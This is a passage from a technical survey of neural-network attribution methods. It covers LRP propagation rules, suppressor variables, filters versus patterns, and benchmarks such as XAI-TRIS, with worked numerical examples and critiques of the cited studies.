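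The design of the relation network explains the difference. Its convolutional layers encode the scene on an 8 by 8 grid of positions. The network forms all $64 \cdot 64 = 4{,}096$ pairs of positions and attaches a numerical summary of the question to each pair. Training has made the scene and question information compatible, so positions that match the question produce stronger activations in the layers above. The $z^+$-rule can trace these activations back to the right object without using the network's final answer.

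Both findings are therefore correct. The heatmaps locate the object the question asks about, as Arras and colleagues found, but they do not explain the network's answer. Sixt and Landgraf point out that retraining the final layers to answer "sphere" instead of "cube" would leave the heatmap unchanged. The retrained network would therefore score the same on a benchmark that only checks whether relevance falls on the right object.

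### Composite rules and contrasts between classes

Composite rules partly solve the problem. With the z-rule in the fully connected layers and a $z^+$-type rule in the convolutional layers, the relevance entering the convolutional layers still depends on the class. Kohlbrenner and colleagues reported that these heatmaps change from one class to another.

Once the $z^+$-rule applies, however, the vectors start to converge again. Sixt and colleagues found that the composite heatmaps on VGG-16 did respond to randomised weights, but mostly in that whole areas became brighter or darker. If the last convolutional layer has 8 by 8 positions, the upper layers control roughly an 8 by 8 grid of brightness levels. The fine detail within each area comes from the lower layers and is nearly the same for every class. So a composite heatmap can highlight the dog or the cat, but the upper layers have little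 effect on whether the ears or the fur stand out.

The composite did not solve even the coarse problem on ResNet-50. That network averages over all positions before its final layer, so the backward pass starts with the same vector at every position. Its last convolutional layers work on a 7 by 7 grid, where a few 3 by 3 filters cover most of the image and mix the relevance together.

Another repair subtracts the heatmap for all other classes from the heatmap for the chosen class. In the example with matrix $M$, subtracting B from A after three layers gives $(0.027, -0.027)$. Rescaling this recovers the difference after one layer exactly, because with two neurons all such differences lie along the same direction. With more neurons, they can lie along different directions, but repeated multiplication also drives them towards the direction that shrinks most slowly. Sixt and colleagues tried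 contrastive LRP, a subtraction method of this kind, and concluded that it does not resolve the underlying convergence.

### Stability against class sensitivity

Montavon and Müller, who helped develop deep Taylor decomposition, returned to the problem with Maess and colleagues in *Uncovering the Structure of Explanation Quality with Spectral Analysis* (2025). They accept that heatmaps lose their connection to the class when the rank collapses. They treat the choice of rule as a compromise between noise and class sensitivity, and do not defend the theory of root points.

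Maess and colleagues put the heatmaps for all classes side by side in one matrix, with a column for each class, scaled so that each column adds up to one. The matrix's singular values $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$ measure how strongly it amplifies vectors in different directions. A large $\sigma_1$ means that the heatmap can contain large positive and negative values that cancel, so they use $1/\sigma_1$ as a measure of stability. If all the other singular values are zero, every class has the same heatmap. They combine the two considerations in one score:

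$$\text{SSM} = \frac{1}{\sigma_1}\sqrt{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 + \dots + \sigma_K^2}.$$

For the γ-rule, they also derive a limit on how much relevance a layer can create. Let $c$ be the largest ratio of negative to positive input among the layer's active neurons. The layer can increase the total absolute relevance by at most the factor

$$1 + \frac{2c}{1 - c + \gamma}.$$

The neuron $\max(0, 2x_1 - x_2)$ at $(1, 0.5)$ has a positive input of 2 and a negative input of 0.5, so $c = 0.25$. The factor is 1.67 for $\gamma = 0$, 1.5 for $\gamma = 0.25$ and 1.29 for $\gamma = 1$. Over ten layers with this ratio, the limits are about 165, 58 and 12, so even a modest $\gamma$ greatly reduces the possible noise.

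Maess and colleagues varied γ on VGG16, using 100 ImageNet images. Raising $\gamma$ from 0.005 to 0.3 removed the noise from the heatmaps but also much of their class sensitivity. The score was highest at $\gamma = 0.04$, which they call a "sweet spot", and the same value was best for an 11-layer network trained on handwritten digits.

The median score at $\gamma = 0.04$ on ImageNet was 1.24, only modestly above the score of 1 for a matrix of rank one. If 1,000 classes had equally strong and completely distinct heatmaps, the score would be about 32. At 1.24, the leading direction alone accounts for $1/1.24^2$, or about 65%, of the sum of squares. Some overlap is legitimate, since all the heatmaps describe the same photograph. Integrated gradients, which is not subject to rank collapse, scored 1.26, so the score hardly separates the two kinds of method.

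Maess and colleagues also ran a deletion test, in which they removed the 5% of pixels marked as most relevant and measured how far the class score fell. The best γ on ImageNet was 0.3, the setting they had used to illustrate poor class sensitivity. Removing the most prominent parts of an object will lower the score for the correct class even if the heatmap would mark the same parts for any other class. A heatmap can therefore do well in a deletion test and still contain little information about the class.

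## Signal, distractor and random noise in a linear model

Many of the problems with deep Taylor decomposition arise only in networks with several layers. But even a linear model's weights, which describe exactly what it computes, can give a false impression of which parts of the input carry information about the target. This happens precisely when the model handles noise well.

### Cancelling a distractor

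Kindermans and colleagues describe the data that reach a neuron as a sum of three parts:

$$x = a s + A n + \varepsilon.$$

The signal $s$ is the number the model should recover, such as a class label. The vector $a$ lists how much each feature changes when $s$ rises by one. The entries of $n$ are the distractors, which are uncorrelated with the signal, and each column of $A$ is the direction in which one distractor moves the features. The last term, $\varepsilon$, is random noise. The values of $s$, $n$ and $\varepsilon$ differ between examples, but $a$ and $A$ are the same for the whole dataset.

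Without the random noise, a linear model with weights $w$ outputs $(w^\top a)s + (w^\top A)n$. This equals $s$ for every example if

$$w^\top a = 1 \qquad\text{and}\qquad w^\top A = 0.$$

The first condition makes the model respond to the signal at the right strength, and the second makes the weights perpendicular to every distractor direction. The signal direction may not be perpendicular to all of them, in which case the weights must point in a different direction from the signal.

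*Learning How to Explain Neural Networks* (Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues, 2017) gives an example with two features. The signal direction is $(1, 0)$, so only the first feature contains the signal. The distractor direction is $(1, 1)$, so the distractor affects both features. The conditions become $w_1 = 1$ and $w_1 + w_2 = 0$, and the only solution is $w = (1, -1)$.

If the signal is 1 and the distractor is 2, the input is $(1 + 2,\ 2) = (3, 2)$ and the output is $3 - 2 = 1$, as it should be. The second feature would be 2 whatever the signal was, so it carries no information about the target. Its weight is nevertheless as large as the first feature's, because the model needs it to measure the distractor and subtract it. In a saliency map, the two pixels would be equally bright. (The distractor's share of the input, $(2, 2)$, has an output of zero, so it is also a root point of this model.)

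If the distractor direction changes to $(d_1, d_2)$, the weights become $(1, -d_1/d_2)$:

| Distractor direction | Weights |
|---|---|
| $(0, 1)$ | $(1, 0)$ |
| $(1, 2)$ | $(1, -0.5)$ |
| $(1, 1)$ | $(1, -1)$ |
| $(2, 1)$ | $(1, -2)$ |
| $(1, -1)$ | $(1, 1)$ |

The signal direction is $(1, 0)$ in every row, but the weight of the uninformative feature ranges from −2 to 1. Changing the signal direction while keeping the distractor fixed only rescales the weights or flips their sign. With the distractor at $(1, 1)$, a signal direction of $(1, 0.5)$ gives weights of $(2, -2)$, and a signal direction of $(0, 1)$ gives $(-1, 1)$. Kindermans and colleagues conclude that the distractor largely determines the direction of the weights, and that nobody can tell from the weights alone which part of the input produced the output.

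### Random noise shrinks the weights

Isotropic noise has no preferred direction, so no choice of weights can cancel it. Suppose there is no distractor, the signal has variance 1, and each feature has independent noise of variance $\sigma^2$. The weights with the smallest mean squared error are then

$$w = \frac{a}{\lVert a\rVert^2 + \sigma^2}.$$

The weights still point in the signal direction but become shorter as the noise grows. For $a = (1, 0)$ they are $(0.8, 0)$ at a noise variance of 0.25 and $(0.5, 0)$ at a variance of 1. Smaller weights let less noise through, but they also underestimate the signal. Kindermans and colleagues note that this has the same effect as L2 regularisation, which penalises large weights during training.

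The only way to reduce isotropic noise is to average over several measurements of the signal. If both features contain the signal, so that $a = (1, 1)$, and the noise variance is 1, the best weights are $(1/3, 1/3)$. The mean squared error is a third of the signal's variance, compared with half when only one feature contains the signal.

Real data usually contain both distractors and random noise. In the two-feature example, with a signal variance of 1 and a distractor variance of 4, the weights are $(1, -1)$ without random noise. Isotropic noise of variance 1 changes them to about $(0.36, -0.29)$, and noise of variance 4 to about $(0.14, -0.07)$. The weights shrink and also turn back towards the signal direction, because subtracting the second feature still removes some of the distractor but now adds random noise. Kindermans and colleagues infer from experiments on VGG-16 that the noise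 reaching neurons in a deep network consists mostly of distractors.

### Filters and patterns

Brain researchers had encountered the same problem earlier. An electrode on the scalp picks up a mixture of many brain processes, along with disturbances such as the heartbeat, and a classifier combines dozens of electrodes to detect one process. In *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) distinguish the filter, the weight vector $w$ that extracts the signal from the data, from the pattern, the vector $a$ that describes how strongly the signal appears in each channel. They warn that a surgeon who used the filter to decide where to cut might remove the wrong tissue and miss the right tissue.

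In one of their examples, an uninformative channel gets more weight than the informative one. The two classes have means of $(1.5, 0)$ and $(-1.5, 0)$, so they differ only in the first channel. The noise in the two channels is correlated, with covariance matrix

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1.02 & -0.30 \\ -0.30 & 0.15 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The best linear classifier has weights in the ratio 1:2. In their sample, the class label had a correlation of 0.83 with the first channel, 0.04 with the second and 0.92 with the classifier's output. For these distributions, a classifier that uses only the first channel misclassifies about 7% of cases, and one that uses both misclassifies about 1%. The second channel is therefore very useful, even though it contains no information about the class by itself.

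The same thing can happen across time points. A classifier that detects a response to a stimulus may subtract the brain activity recorded beforehand. It then has large weights for a period before the stimulus appeared.

Haufe and colleagues also show how to calculate the pattern from the filter. For a model with a single output $y = w^\top x$, it is

$$a = \frac{\operatorname{cov}[x, y]}{\operatorname{var}(y)} = \frac{\Sigma_x w}{w^\top \Sigma_x w},$$

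where $\Sigma_x$ is the covariance matrix of the features. Each entry is the slope of a regression that predicts one feature from the output. The result is unique if the rest of the data, after removing $a y$, is uncorrelated with the output.

In the two-feature example, with a signal variance of 1 and a distractor variance of 4, this gives

$$\Sigma_x w = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 4 \\ 4 & 4 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

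The variance of the output is 1, so the pattern is $(1, 0)$, the true signal direction. A stronger distractor would not change the pattern. For a model fitted by least squares, the covariance of the input with the true target gives the same direction as its covariance with the model's output. However, if the model extracts something other than the signal, the formula returns the pattern for that instead.

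The filter and the pattern are proportional when the features are uncorrelated and have equal variance. Haufe and colleagues say that channels in real brain recordings are rarely uncorrelated, and neighbouring pixels in a photograph are usually correlated too. Forcing most of the weights to zero doesn't solve the problem, because a good model may need the uninformative channel.

### Suppressor variables

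Statisticians call a feature like $x_2$ a suppressor variable. It has no statistical association with the target, but a model can use it to remove a distractor from another feature. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2023) gives a medical example. Suppose a substance in the blood indicates a disease, and its normal level differs between men and women, although the disease is equally common in both. A model can diagnose more accurately if it subtracts the normal level for the patient's sex. A doctor who sees that the patient's sex influenced the diagnosis may wrongly conclude that sex is a risk factor.

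Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, use a blood sugar test taken after breakfast. They model the reading as

$$G = 85 + 0.4\,C + 40\,Y + U,$$

where $C$ is the amount of carbohydrate eaten, $Y$ is 1 for a patient with diabetes and 0 otherwise, and $U$ is noise with a standard deviation of 10. Consider a reading of 130. Without breakfast, the expected reading is 85 for a healthy patient and 125 for one with diabetes, so the patient very probably has diabetes. If the patient ate 100 units of carbohydrate, the expected readings are 125 and 165, and the patient is probably healthy. The model therefore correctly treats a large breakfast as evidence against diabetes, and an attribution method gives it negative relevance. But someone who reads this as a medical finding would think that carbohydrates protect against diabetes.

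The cause is collider bias. Diabetes and breakfast are independent, but both raise the reading. Among people with the same reading, those who ate a larger breakfast are therefore less likely to have diabetes. In a photograph, a patch of background could play the role of breakfast, because it shows how bright the light is and a model can use it to correct the brightness of the object.

### Benchmarks with a known answer

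To measure how often heatmaps mark suppressors, researchers need data in which they know the informative pixels. Wilming and colleagues generated 8-by-8-pixel images from the linear model above. The signal appeared in the upper left and lower left corners, and the distractor in the upper left and upper right. All pixels also had correlated random noise. Wilming and colleagues count a pixel as important only if it is statistically associated with the class, so by their standard any relevance in the right half was a mistake.

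They made 100 datasets of 1,000 images at each of five signal strengths and trained linear classifiers on them. At the highest strength, the classifiers were almost always right. They scored each heatmap by its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen informative pixel above a randomly chosen uninformative one, so guessing would score 0.5.

The covariance pattern scored nearly perfectly at the highest signal strength. LIME, which perturbs an input many times and fits a small linear model to the outputs, stayed around 0.6. LRP and deep Taylor decomposition were in between. In one dataset that Wilming and colleagues show, both methods gave the upper right corner about as much relevance as the upper left. LRP also gave the upper right more relevance than the lower left, which had signal but no distractor.

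The pattern scores high, as expected, because it measures the same association that defines the correct answer. The other methods' much lower scores on classifiers that made almost no errors are more informative.

Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023), in *XAI-TRIS*, extended the test to nonlinear problems. Their images of 64 by 64 pixels contained T- and L-shaped figures made of four blocks. There were four tasks:

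- In the linear task, a T in one corner indicated one class and an L in the opposite corner indicated the other.
- The multiplicative task was the same, but the shape multiplied the background instead of being an addition to it.
- In the rigid task, the shape had a random position and rotation.
- In the XOR task, every image contained both shapes, and the class depended on whether they were both bright or both dark, or one of each.

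The background was independent noise for each pixel, smoothed noise, or a photograph from ImageNet. Smoothing creates suppressors because it makes the background just outside a shape similar to the background underneath it. Clark and colleagues generated 40,000 images for each scenario and applied 16 methods to a linear model, a fully connected network and a convolutional network. All three models had at least 80% accuracy.

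In most cases the heatmaps were worse with smoothed backgrounds than with independent noise. In the rigid and XOR tasks with smoothed backgrounds, nearly all the methods did worse than a Laplace filter, which marks edges in the image without using the network. Heatmaps also differed greatly between networks of about equal accuracy.

Some of this may be due to the design. Sharp shapes on a smooth background are ideal for an edge filter, and Clark and colleagues advise caution about the rigid task because its shapes stood out unusually clearly. They also adjusted the signal strength in each scenario to reach the required accuracy. In the multiplicative task it was 0.64 with independent noise and 0.04 with smoothed noise, so the images differed in signal strength as well as background.

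*Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) removed this confound in a small version of the XOR task by fixing the signal strength and gradually replacing independent noise with smoothed noise. Every method it compared got worse except its own, PatternLocal. This is better evidence that correlated backgrounds make attributions worse, at least for that task.

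Wilming and colleagues caution that the effect may vary widely between applications and that their percentages may not hold elsewhere. Neither benchmark shows how common strong suppressors are in ordinary photographs.

### The statistical association property

In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026) turn the standard behind these benchmarks into a formal requirement. A method has the statistical association property if it only marks features that are associated with the target:

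$$x_j \text{ is marked as important} \;\Rightarrow\; x_j \text{ and } y \text{ are statistically dependent.}$$

They argue that people rely on this property whenever they use a heatmap to check a model against expert knowledge, discover new relationships or decide what to change in the world. According to their survey of earlier results, the gradient, LRP, deep Taylor decomposition, integrated gradients, LIME and Shapley values all lack it. One counterexample is enough to show that a method lacks the property. For example, gradient × input gives the two features of the input $(3, 2)$ scores of 3 and −2, although the second is a suppressor.

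Deletion tests do not reveal the problem, because removing a suppressor makes predictions worse, so a heatmap that marks it looks faithful. In the two-feature example, replacing $x_2$ with zero changes the output from 1 to 3, although the correct answer is still 1.

Haufe and colleagues acknowledge that the property is necessary but not sufficient. A blank heatmap has it, and so does a map of the covariance between each pixel and the label, which is the same for every model trained on the data.

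Testing each feature separately can also be too strict. Suppose the target is 1 if two coins land differently and 0 if they match. Neither coin alone is associated with the target, but together they determine it completely. A method with the property could not mark either coin as important. The XOR task in XAI-TRIS has the same structure, since each shape is bright half the time in both classes. Its answer key still counts the shapes as important, because Clark and colleagues also accept features related to the target by construction.

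Martin and Haufe agree that features need to be assessed in combination, and propose a causal version of the Shapley value to do so. An ordinary Shapley value measures how much a feature changes the expected target once other features are known. Theirs instead measures the change when someone sets the other features to fixed values by intervention:

$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X_j, \operatorname{do}(S)] - \mathbb{E}[Y \mid \operatorname{do}(S)].$$

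If an experimenter sets the blood sugar reading to 130, it no longer depends on breakfast or diabetes, so knowing about breakfast doesn't help predict diabetes. Breakfast then gets a score of zero, whereas both coins still get credit. The method requires a diagram of which variables cause which, and it is generally impossible to work one out from data alone. Such a diagram would be hard to draw for the thousands of pixels in a photograph.

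### Explaining the model or the data

A heatmap that marks a suppressor may describe the model correctly, as Kim and colleagues' saliency maps did when they marked the random patch. At the input $(3, 2)$, raising only the second feature to 3 lowers the output from 1 to 0. The heatmap should show this dependence to anyone who needs to know what would happen if the second sensor failed.

In this example, a heatmap cannot both be faithful to the model and have the statistical association property. Under the infidelity measure of Yeh and colleagues, with independent perturbations of variance $s^2$, the filter $(1, -1)$ has an infidelity of zero and the pattern $(1, 0)$ has one of $s^2$. Any heatmap with zero infidelity must mark the suppressor.

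Wilming and colleagues accept that knowing how a feature influences a model can be useful, for example in debugging, but they consider it insufficient because correlated features do not change separately in real data. If the distractor rises from 2 to 3, both features rise, the input becomes $(4, 3)$ and the output is still 1. Across the data, the output is independent of $x_2$. Because of such cases, Haufe and colleagues question what it means to say that a model "uses" a feature.

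The two sides are answering different questions, all of which have definite answers in the example. With a signal variance of 1 and a distractor variance of 4, they are:

| Question | Answer | What one needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Does the output change if only $x_2$ changes? | Yes, by −1 per unit | The model |
| Does the output vary with $x_2$ across the data? | No | The model and the data |
| Does $x_2$ alone help to predict the target? | No | The data |
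| Does $x_2$ help once $x_1$ is known? | Yes, the mean squared error falls from 0.8 to 0 | The data |

No method can answer the questions about the data from the model alone. Suppose another model has the same weights, $(1, -1)$, but predicts a company's profit from its revenue and costs. Revenue and costs vary independently, so costs are strongly associated with profit. At the input $(3, 2)$, a method that receives only the weights and the input must return the same heatmap for both models, even though the second feature is informative about the target only in the profit model.

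A heatmap that marks a suppressor is therefore easy to misread. Haufe and colleagues give the example of a hiring model that puts weight on a protected attribute, such as sex. The model may be favouring one group, or it may be removing the effect of sex from another feature. The heatmap would look the same in both cases, so a regulator would have to study the data to tell which. A heatmap of the model alone is also unsuitable for scientific discovery, where the aim is to learn what the data contain.

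### PatternLocal

PatternLocal, by Gjølbye and colleagues, combines the model with the data. It first approximates the network near one image by a linear model with weights $w$, using LIME or a similar method. It then converts this local filter into a pattern, giving more weight to training images that are close to the one in question:

$$a = \frac{\operatorname{cov}_k[x, \tilde y]}{\operatorname{var}_k(\tilde y) + \lambda}, \qquad \tilde y = w^\top x.$$

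The subscript $k$ stands for weighting by distance, and $\lambda$ stabilises the result when few images are nearby. Gjølbye and colleagues use the output $\tilde y$ of the linear approximation instead of the true label, because using the label would explain the task rather than the model.

Their toy example has two signals, $s_1$ and $s_2$, and a distractor $d$. The features are $x_1 = s_1 + d$, $x_2 = s_2 - d$ and $x_3 = d$, and the class depends on the sign of $s_1 s_2$. The ideal model computes $(x_1 - x_3)(x_2 + x_3)$, which equals $s_1 s_2$. At $s_1 = 1$ and $s_2 = 2$, its gradient is $(2, 1, -1)$, so the suppressor $x_3$ gets as much weight in magnitude as $x_2$. If $s_1$, $s_2$ and $d$ each have variance 1, the covariance of the features with $\tilde y$ is $(2, 1, 0)$, which gives the suppressor no weight.

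Gjølbye and colleagues claim this result for any weighting that depends only on distance, but their calculation uses the covariances of the whole dataset. Giving more weight to nearby examples changes the covariances. With a Gaussian weighting of width 1 around the input, the pattern is proportional to $(2, 1.27, -0.36)$, and as the width shrinks, the pattern approaches the direction of the gradient, $(2, 1, -1)$. Removing the suppressor therefore requires a wide neighbourhood, but a linear approximation of a network is usually most accurate in a narrow one.

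On XAI-TRIS with a fully connected network, PatternLocal clearly outperformed the other methods in the XOR and rigid tasks, except that edge filters did as well or better in the rigid task with smoothed backgrounds. However, Gjølbye and colleagues chose PatternLocal's settings, including the width of the neighbourhood, by comparing heatmaps of validation images with the known answer, which is not available in real applications. They tuned some of the competing methods in the same way, but the plain saliency map has no settings to tune.

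They also tested it on brain scans with artificial lesions, where a convolutional network had to distinguish round lesions from irregular ones. They measured how far the relevance would have to move to match the lesions, as a fraction of the largest possible distance, so lower is better. PatternLocal scored 0.166, worse than integrated gradients (0.101) and the plain saliency map (0.124). When they kept only regions with relevance above 0.9, PatternLocal scored best, at 0.102 compared with 0.166 for integrated gradients. Even then, 83% of its relevance lay outside the lesions, compared with 54% for integrated gradients, whose results varied widely from scan to scan. These results do not support their conclusion that PatternLocal consistently outperforms existing methods.

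PatternLocal also needs training images in which the same position means roughly the same thing, as in aligned brain scans. In ordinary photographs an object can appear anywhere, and Gjølbye and colleagues warn that the method may fail on such images.

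## How propagation rules respond to noisy inputs

Choosing a root point splits a neuron's input into the root, where the neuron outputs zero, and the remainder, which is the only part that receives relevance. Kindermans and colleagues recognised this as the split between signal and noise (the distractor) in the linear data model, where a good filter outputs zero for every distractor. They proposed choosing roots according to how the data vary with the task, whereas Montavon and colleagues had chosen them according to which inputs a layer can receive.

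Take a ReLU neuron that is on, with weights $w$, no bias and output $y$. Moving away from the input along a direction $v$ until the output reaches zero gives

$$x = \frac{v}{w^\top v}\,y + \tilde x, \qquad w^\top \tilde x = 0.$$

The rule treats the first term as signal and the root $\tilde x$ as noise. The equation holds for every direction that changes the output, so a researcher cannot tell from the weights and the input which split is correct. Choosing a propagation rule therefore also means making an assumption about noise.

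### What each rule treats as signal

The z-rule uses the input as the direction for choosing a root point, and places that root at zero. It therefore treats the whole input as signal, which is right only if the data contain no noise.

The $w^2$-rule moves in the direction of the weights and treats everything orthogonal to them as noise. Kindermans and colleagues point out that the saliency map rests on the same assumption. The assumption fails when a distractor makes the weights point in a different direction from the signal.

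Montavon and colleagues meant the $w^2$-rule only for the first layer. In a hidden layer, it would give relevance to inactive neurons. Kindermans and colleagues adapted it for the whole network by setting the direction to zero wherever the input is zero. They called the result the $w^+$-rule, where the plus sign refers to active inputs. Unlike the $z^+$-rule, the $w^+$-rule keeps negative weights.

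Their a-rule estimates the signal direction from data. For each input of a neuron, it fits a regression that predicts the input from the neuron's total before the ReLU. With $x_i^{(n)}$ and $y^{(n)}$ for the values in training example $n$, the slope and the relevance are

$$a_i = \frac{\sum_n x_i^{(n)} y^{(n)}}{\sum_n \big(y^{(n)}\big)^2}, \qquad R_i = a_i w_i\, y.$$

If the inputs average zero, this is the pattern formula of Haufe and colleagues applied to every neuron. The shares $a_i w_i$ always add up to one, but some can be negative. For example, a signal direction of $(1, 0.5)$ and weights of $(2, -2)$ give shares of 2 and −1.

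The a-rule divides a neuron's relevance in the same proportions for every image. The $a^+$-rule leaves out inputs that are zero and rescales the remaining shares, so the division depends on the image. It does this only in layers that follow a ReLU.

The two-feature model shows how the rules differ. Its signal direction is $(1, 0)$, its distractor direction is $(1, 1)$ and its weights are $(1, -1)$. The input $(3, 2)$ contains a signal of 1 and a distractor of 2, and produces an output of 1. Adding random noise of $(0.3, -0.2)$ changes the input to $(3.3, 1.8)$ and raises the output to 1.5.

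| Method | Treated as signal in $(3, 2)$ | Treated as noise | Heatmap without noise | Heatmap with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| z-rule | $(3, 2)$ | $(0, 0)$ | $(3, -2)$ | $(3.3, -1.8)$ |
| $w^2$-rule | $(0.5, -0.5)$ | $(2.5, 2.5)$ | $(0.5, 0.5)$ | $(0.75, 0.75)$ |
| a-rule | $(1, 0)$ | $(2, 2)$ | $(1, 0)$ | $(1.5, 0)$ |
| Gradient | – | – | $(1, -1)$ | $(1, -1)$ |

Both inputs are active, so the $w^+$-rule agrees with the $w^2$-rule here. Only the a-rule's root matches the distractor's real contribution of $(2, 2)$.

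The rules also respond differently to a change in the distractor. If the distractor rises from 2 to 3 without random noise, the output stays at 1 and the $w^2$- and a-rule heatmaps don't change, but the z-rule heatmap changes from $(3, -2)$ to $(4, -3)$.

The $w^+$-rule has its own weakness. At the input $(1, 0)$, it gives all the relevance to the first feature because the second is zero. If noise raises the second feature to 0.001, each feature gets half. A hidden neuron that noise has barely activated can therefore receive a large share of the relevance, whereas under the z- and $z^+$-rules its share grows gradually with its activation.

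### Variance under isotropic noise

Suppose the weights and the signal direction are fixed, and each input has independent noise $\eta_i$ of variance $\sigma^2$ that is too weak to switch the neuron off. The output then has variance $\lVert w\rVert^2\sigma^2$, or $2\sigma^2$ in the example.

Under the z-rule, entry $i$ is $w_i(x_i + \eta_i)$. It contains only the noise in its own input:

$$\operatorname{var}(R_i) = w_i^2\sigma^2 = \sigma^2.$$

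The $w^2$-rule gives each input a fixed share of the output, so every entry contains noise from all the inputs:

$$\operatorname{var}(R_i) = \left(\frac{w_i^2}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\right)^2 \lVert w\rVert^2\sigma^2 = \frac{w_i^4\,\sigma^2}{\lVert w\rVert^2} = \frac{\sigma^2}{2}.$$

The a-rule's shares are also fixed, at 1 and 0:

$$\operatorname{var}(R_i) = (a_i w_i)^2\lVert w\rVert^2\sigma^2 = 2\sigma^2 \ \text{ and } \ 0.$$

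The gradient has no variance, because it does not depend on the input as long as the neuron stays on.

The $w^2$-rule's entries vary less than the z-rule's, but they average $(0.5, 0.5)$ instead of the correct $(1, 0)$, so half the relevance goes to the suppressor, a feature with no signal. The expected squared error relative to the correct split is $0.5 + \sigma^2$ for the $w^2$-rule and $2\sigma^2$ for the a-rule. For a neuron without a ReLU, the $w^2$-rule would therefore have the lower expected error once $\sigma^2$ exceeds 0.5, even though it still assigns relevance to the suppressor.

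The heatmaps $(0.5, 0.5)$ and $(0.75, 0.75)$ look identical after the usual rescaling for display. Under the $w^2$- or the a-rule, weak random noise cannot change the displayed heatmap for a single neuron, but it can for a network, because it affects some hidden neurons more than others and switches some of them on or off.

### Noise that has reached the output

With the noise added, all three rules produce relevances that add up to 1.5, although the signal is only 1. The extra 0.5 is noise that passed through the filter. Because relevance is conserved, each rule must distribute this noise among the entries, and the sum of the entries has variance $2\sigma^2$ in every case. The z-rule's two entries vary independently, the $w^2$-rule's rise and fall together, and the a-rule puts all the variation in one entry.

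Giving up conservation would not solve the problem. A signal of 1.5 and a distractor of 1.8, without any random noise, also produce the input $(3.3, 1.8)$. Since the input and weights are the same in both cases, a rule has to return the same heatmap. It could shrink all relevances by a factor that reflects the usual noise level, but this would also shrink the relevance of genuine signals, so the network itself has to reduce the noise.

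Noise seems to decrease towards the higher layers of deep networks. Kindermans and colleagues cite earlier work by Montavon and others that found this, and conclude that the z-rule is reliable for the upper layers but should be used with caution in the lower layers when the data are noisy. Composite rules later followed the same pattern, with the z-rule near the output and other rules below it.

### The experiment with noisy digits

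Kindermans and colleagues tested their rules on MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits, using a network with one hidden layer of 200 ReLU neurons. Pixel values ranged from 0 to 1, and the added Gaussian noise had standard deviations from 0 to 0.8, so the strongest noise was almost as large as the difference between black and white. They compared the saliency map with the z-, $w^+$- and $a^+$-rules.

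The saliency map was grainy in the background even without noise, but changed little as the noise increased. The z-rule gave a crisp heatmap for the clean digit, but the heatmap deteriorated as noise increased. Noise affected the $w^+$- and $a^+$-rules much less. The $w^+$-rule spread positive relevance over the whole image, while the $a^+$-rule concentrated it on the centre, where the digits differ.

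The z-rule's heatmaps look crisp partly because of an artefact, as Kindermans and colleagues acknowledge. Black pixels have a value of zero, so the rule leaves a black background blank whatever the network has learned. Noise gives these pixels nonzero values, which makes the graininess of the gradient visible there. Some of the heatmaps' deterioration under noise is therefore only the loss of this artefact.

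The blank background can also contain evidence. For an image of a 4, both the saliency map and the $a^+$-rule marked the gap at the top and the area at the bottom, where extra ink would turn the digit into a 9 or an 8. The z-rule can't mark a black gap. On other digits, with a noise level of 0.2, the $a^+$-rule gave more relevance to the black areas beside the digit than to the digit itself. This could correctly describe what the network responds to or be an error in the estimated direction.

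The pictures alone are not enough to tell which of these possibilities is correct. Kindermans and colleagues reported no scores, called their evaluation preliminary, and asked for benchmarks in which the relevant part of the image is known.

They also did not say whether they trained a new network for each noise level or added noise to the inputs of a single network. This affects how to read three of the four results:

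- They took the stable saliency map as a sign that the network keeps using the same pixels. With a single network, the gradient changes only when some of the 200 hidden neurons switch on or off, so a stable map shows only that few of the important ones did. With separate networks, it would mean that training at different noise levels produced similar weights, which is a stronger finding.
- Pixels near the edge of a clean MNIST image are almost always black. Training cannot adjust a weight whose input is always zero, so these weights keep their random starting values unless weight decay, a penalty on large weights, shrinks them. The $w^+$-rule's relevance at the edge may come from such leftover weights. If the network had trained on noisy images, it would have had a reason to reduce them.
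- The $a^+$-rule depends on the data for its regressions as well as on the weights.

The two-feature model shows how large the last effect can be. Let the signal have variance 1, the distractor variance 4 and the random noise variance 1:

| Weights trained on | Regressions fitted to | Share of each feature |
|---|---|---|
| Clean data | Clean data | 1 and 0 |
| Clean data | Noisy data | 0.67 and 0.33 |
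| Noisy data | Noisy data | 1 and 0 |

In the second row, the random noise passes through the weights into the output, so the regression gives a slope along the weights as well as the signal. As the noise gets stronger, the shares approach one half each and the a-rule turns into the $w^2$-rule. Retraining the weights on noisy data removes the error.

### Noise added after training

Later experiments measured the change in the heatmap. Dombrowski, Anders and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, added Gaussian noise to all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images and correlated the heatmaps of the clean and noisy versions. They call the noisy images adversarial, but the noise was random. Their convolutional network had an accuracy of about 86%. For LRP they used the rules of deep Taylor decomposition, with the $z^{\mathcal B}$-rule in the first layer and the $z^+$-rule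 above it. With noise of 2.5% of the pixel range, the correlations were:

| Method | Ordinary network | Network trained for stable heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.32 | 0.73 |
| Gradient × input | 0.44 | 0.76 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.78 | 0.94 |
| LRP with $z^+$ and $z^{\mathcal B}$ | 0.91 | 0.98 |

The gradient's correlation had already fallen to 0.73 at a noise level of 0.5% and to 0.57 at 1%. Accuracy fell much more slowly, so the heatmaps often changed when the prediction did not.

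In the MNIST experiment, by contrast, the saliency map was stable under far stronger noise and the z-rule was not. Differences between the networks and images explain much of this. A gradient can change more abruptly in a network with several convolutional layers and max-pooling than in one with a single hidden layer. Photographs also lack the large background of exact zeros that noise disturbs in MNIST images. Noise of 2.5% is small compared with the contrast in most photographs, so multiplying the gradient by noisy pixels adds little to the change. The instability of gradient × input in the photograph experiment must therefore come mainly from the gradient.

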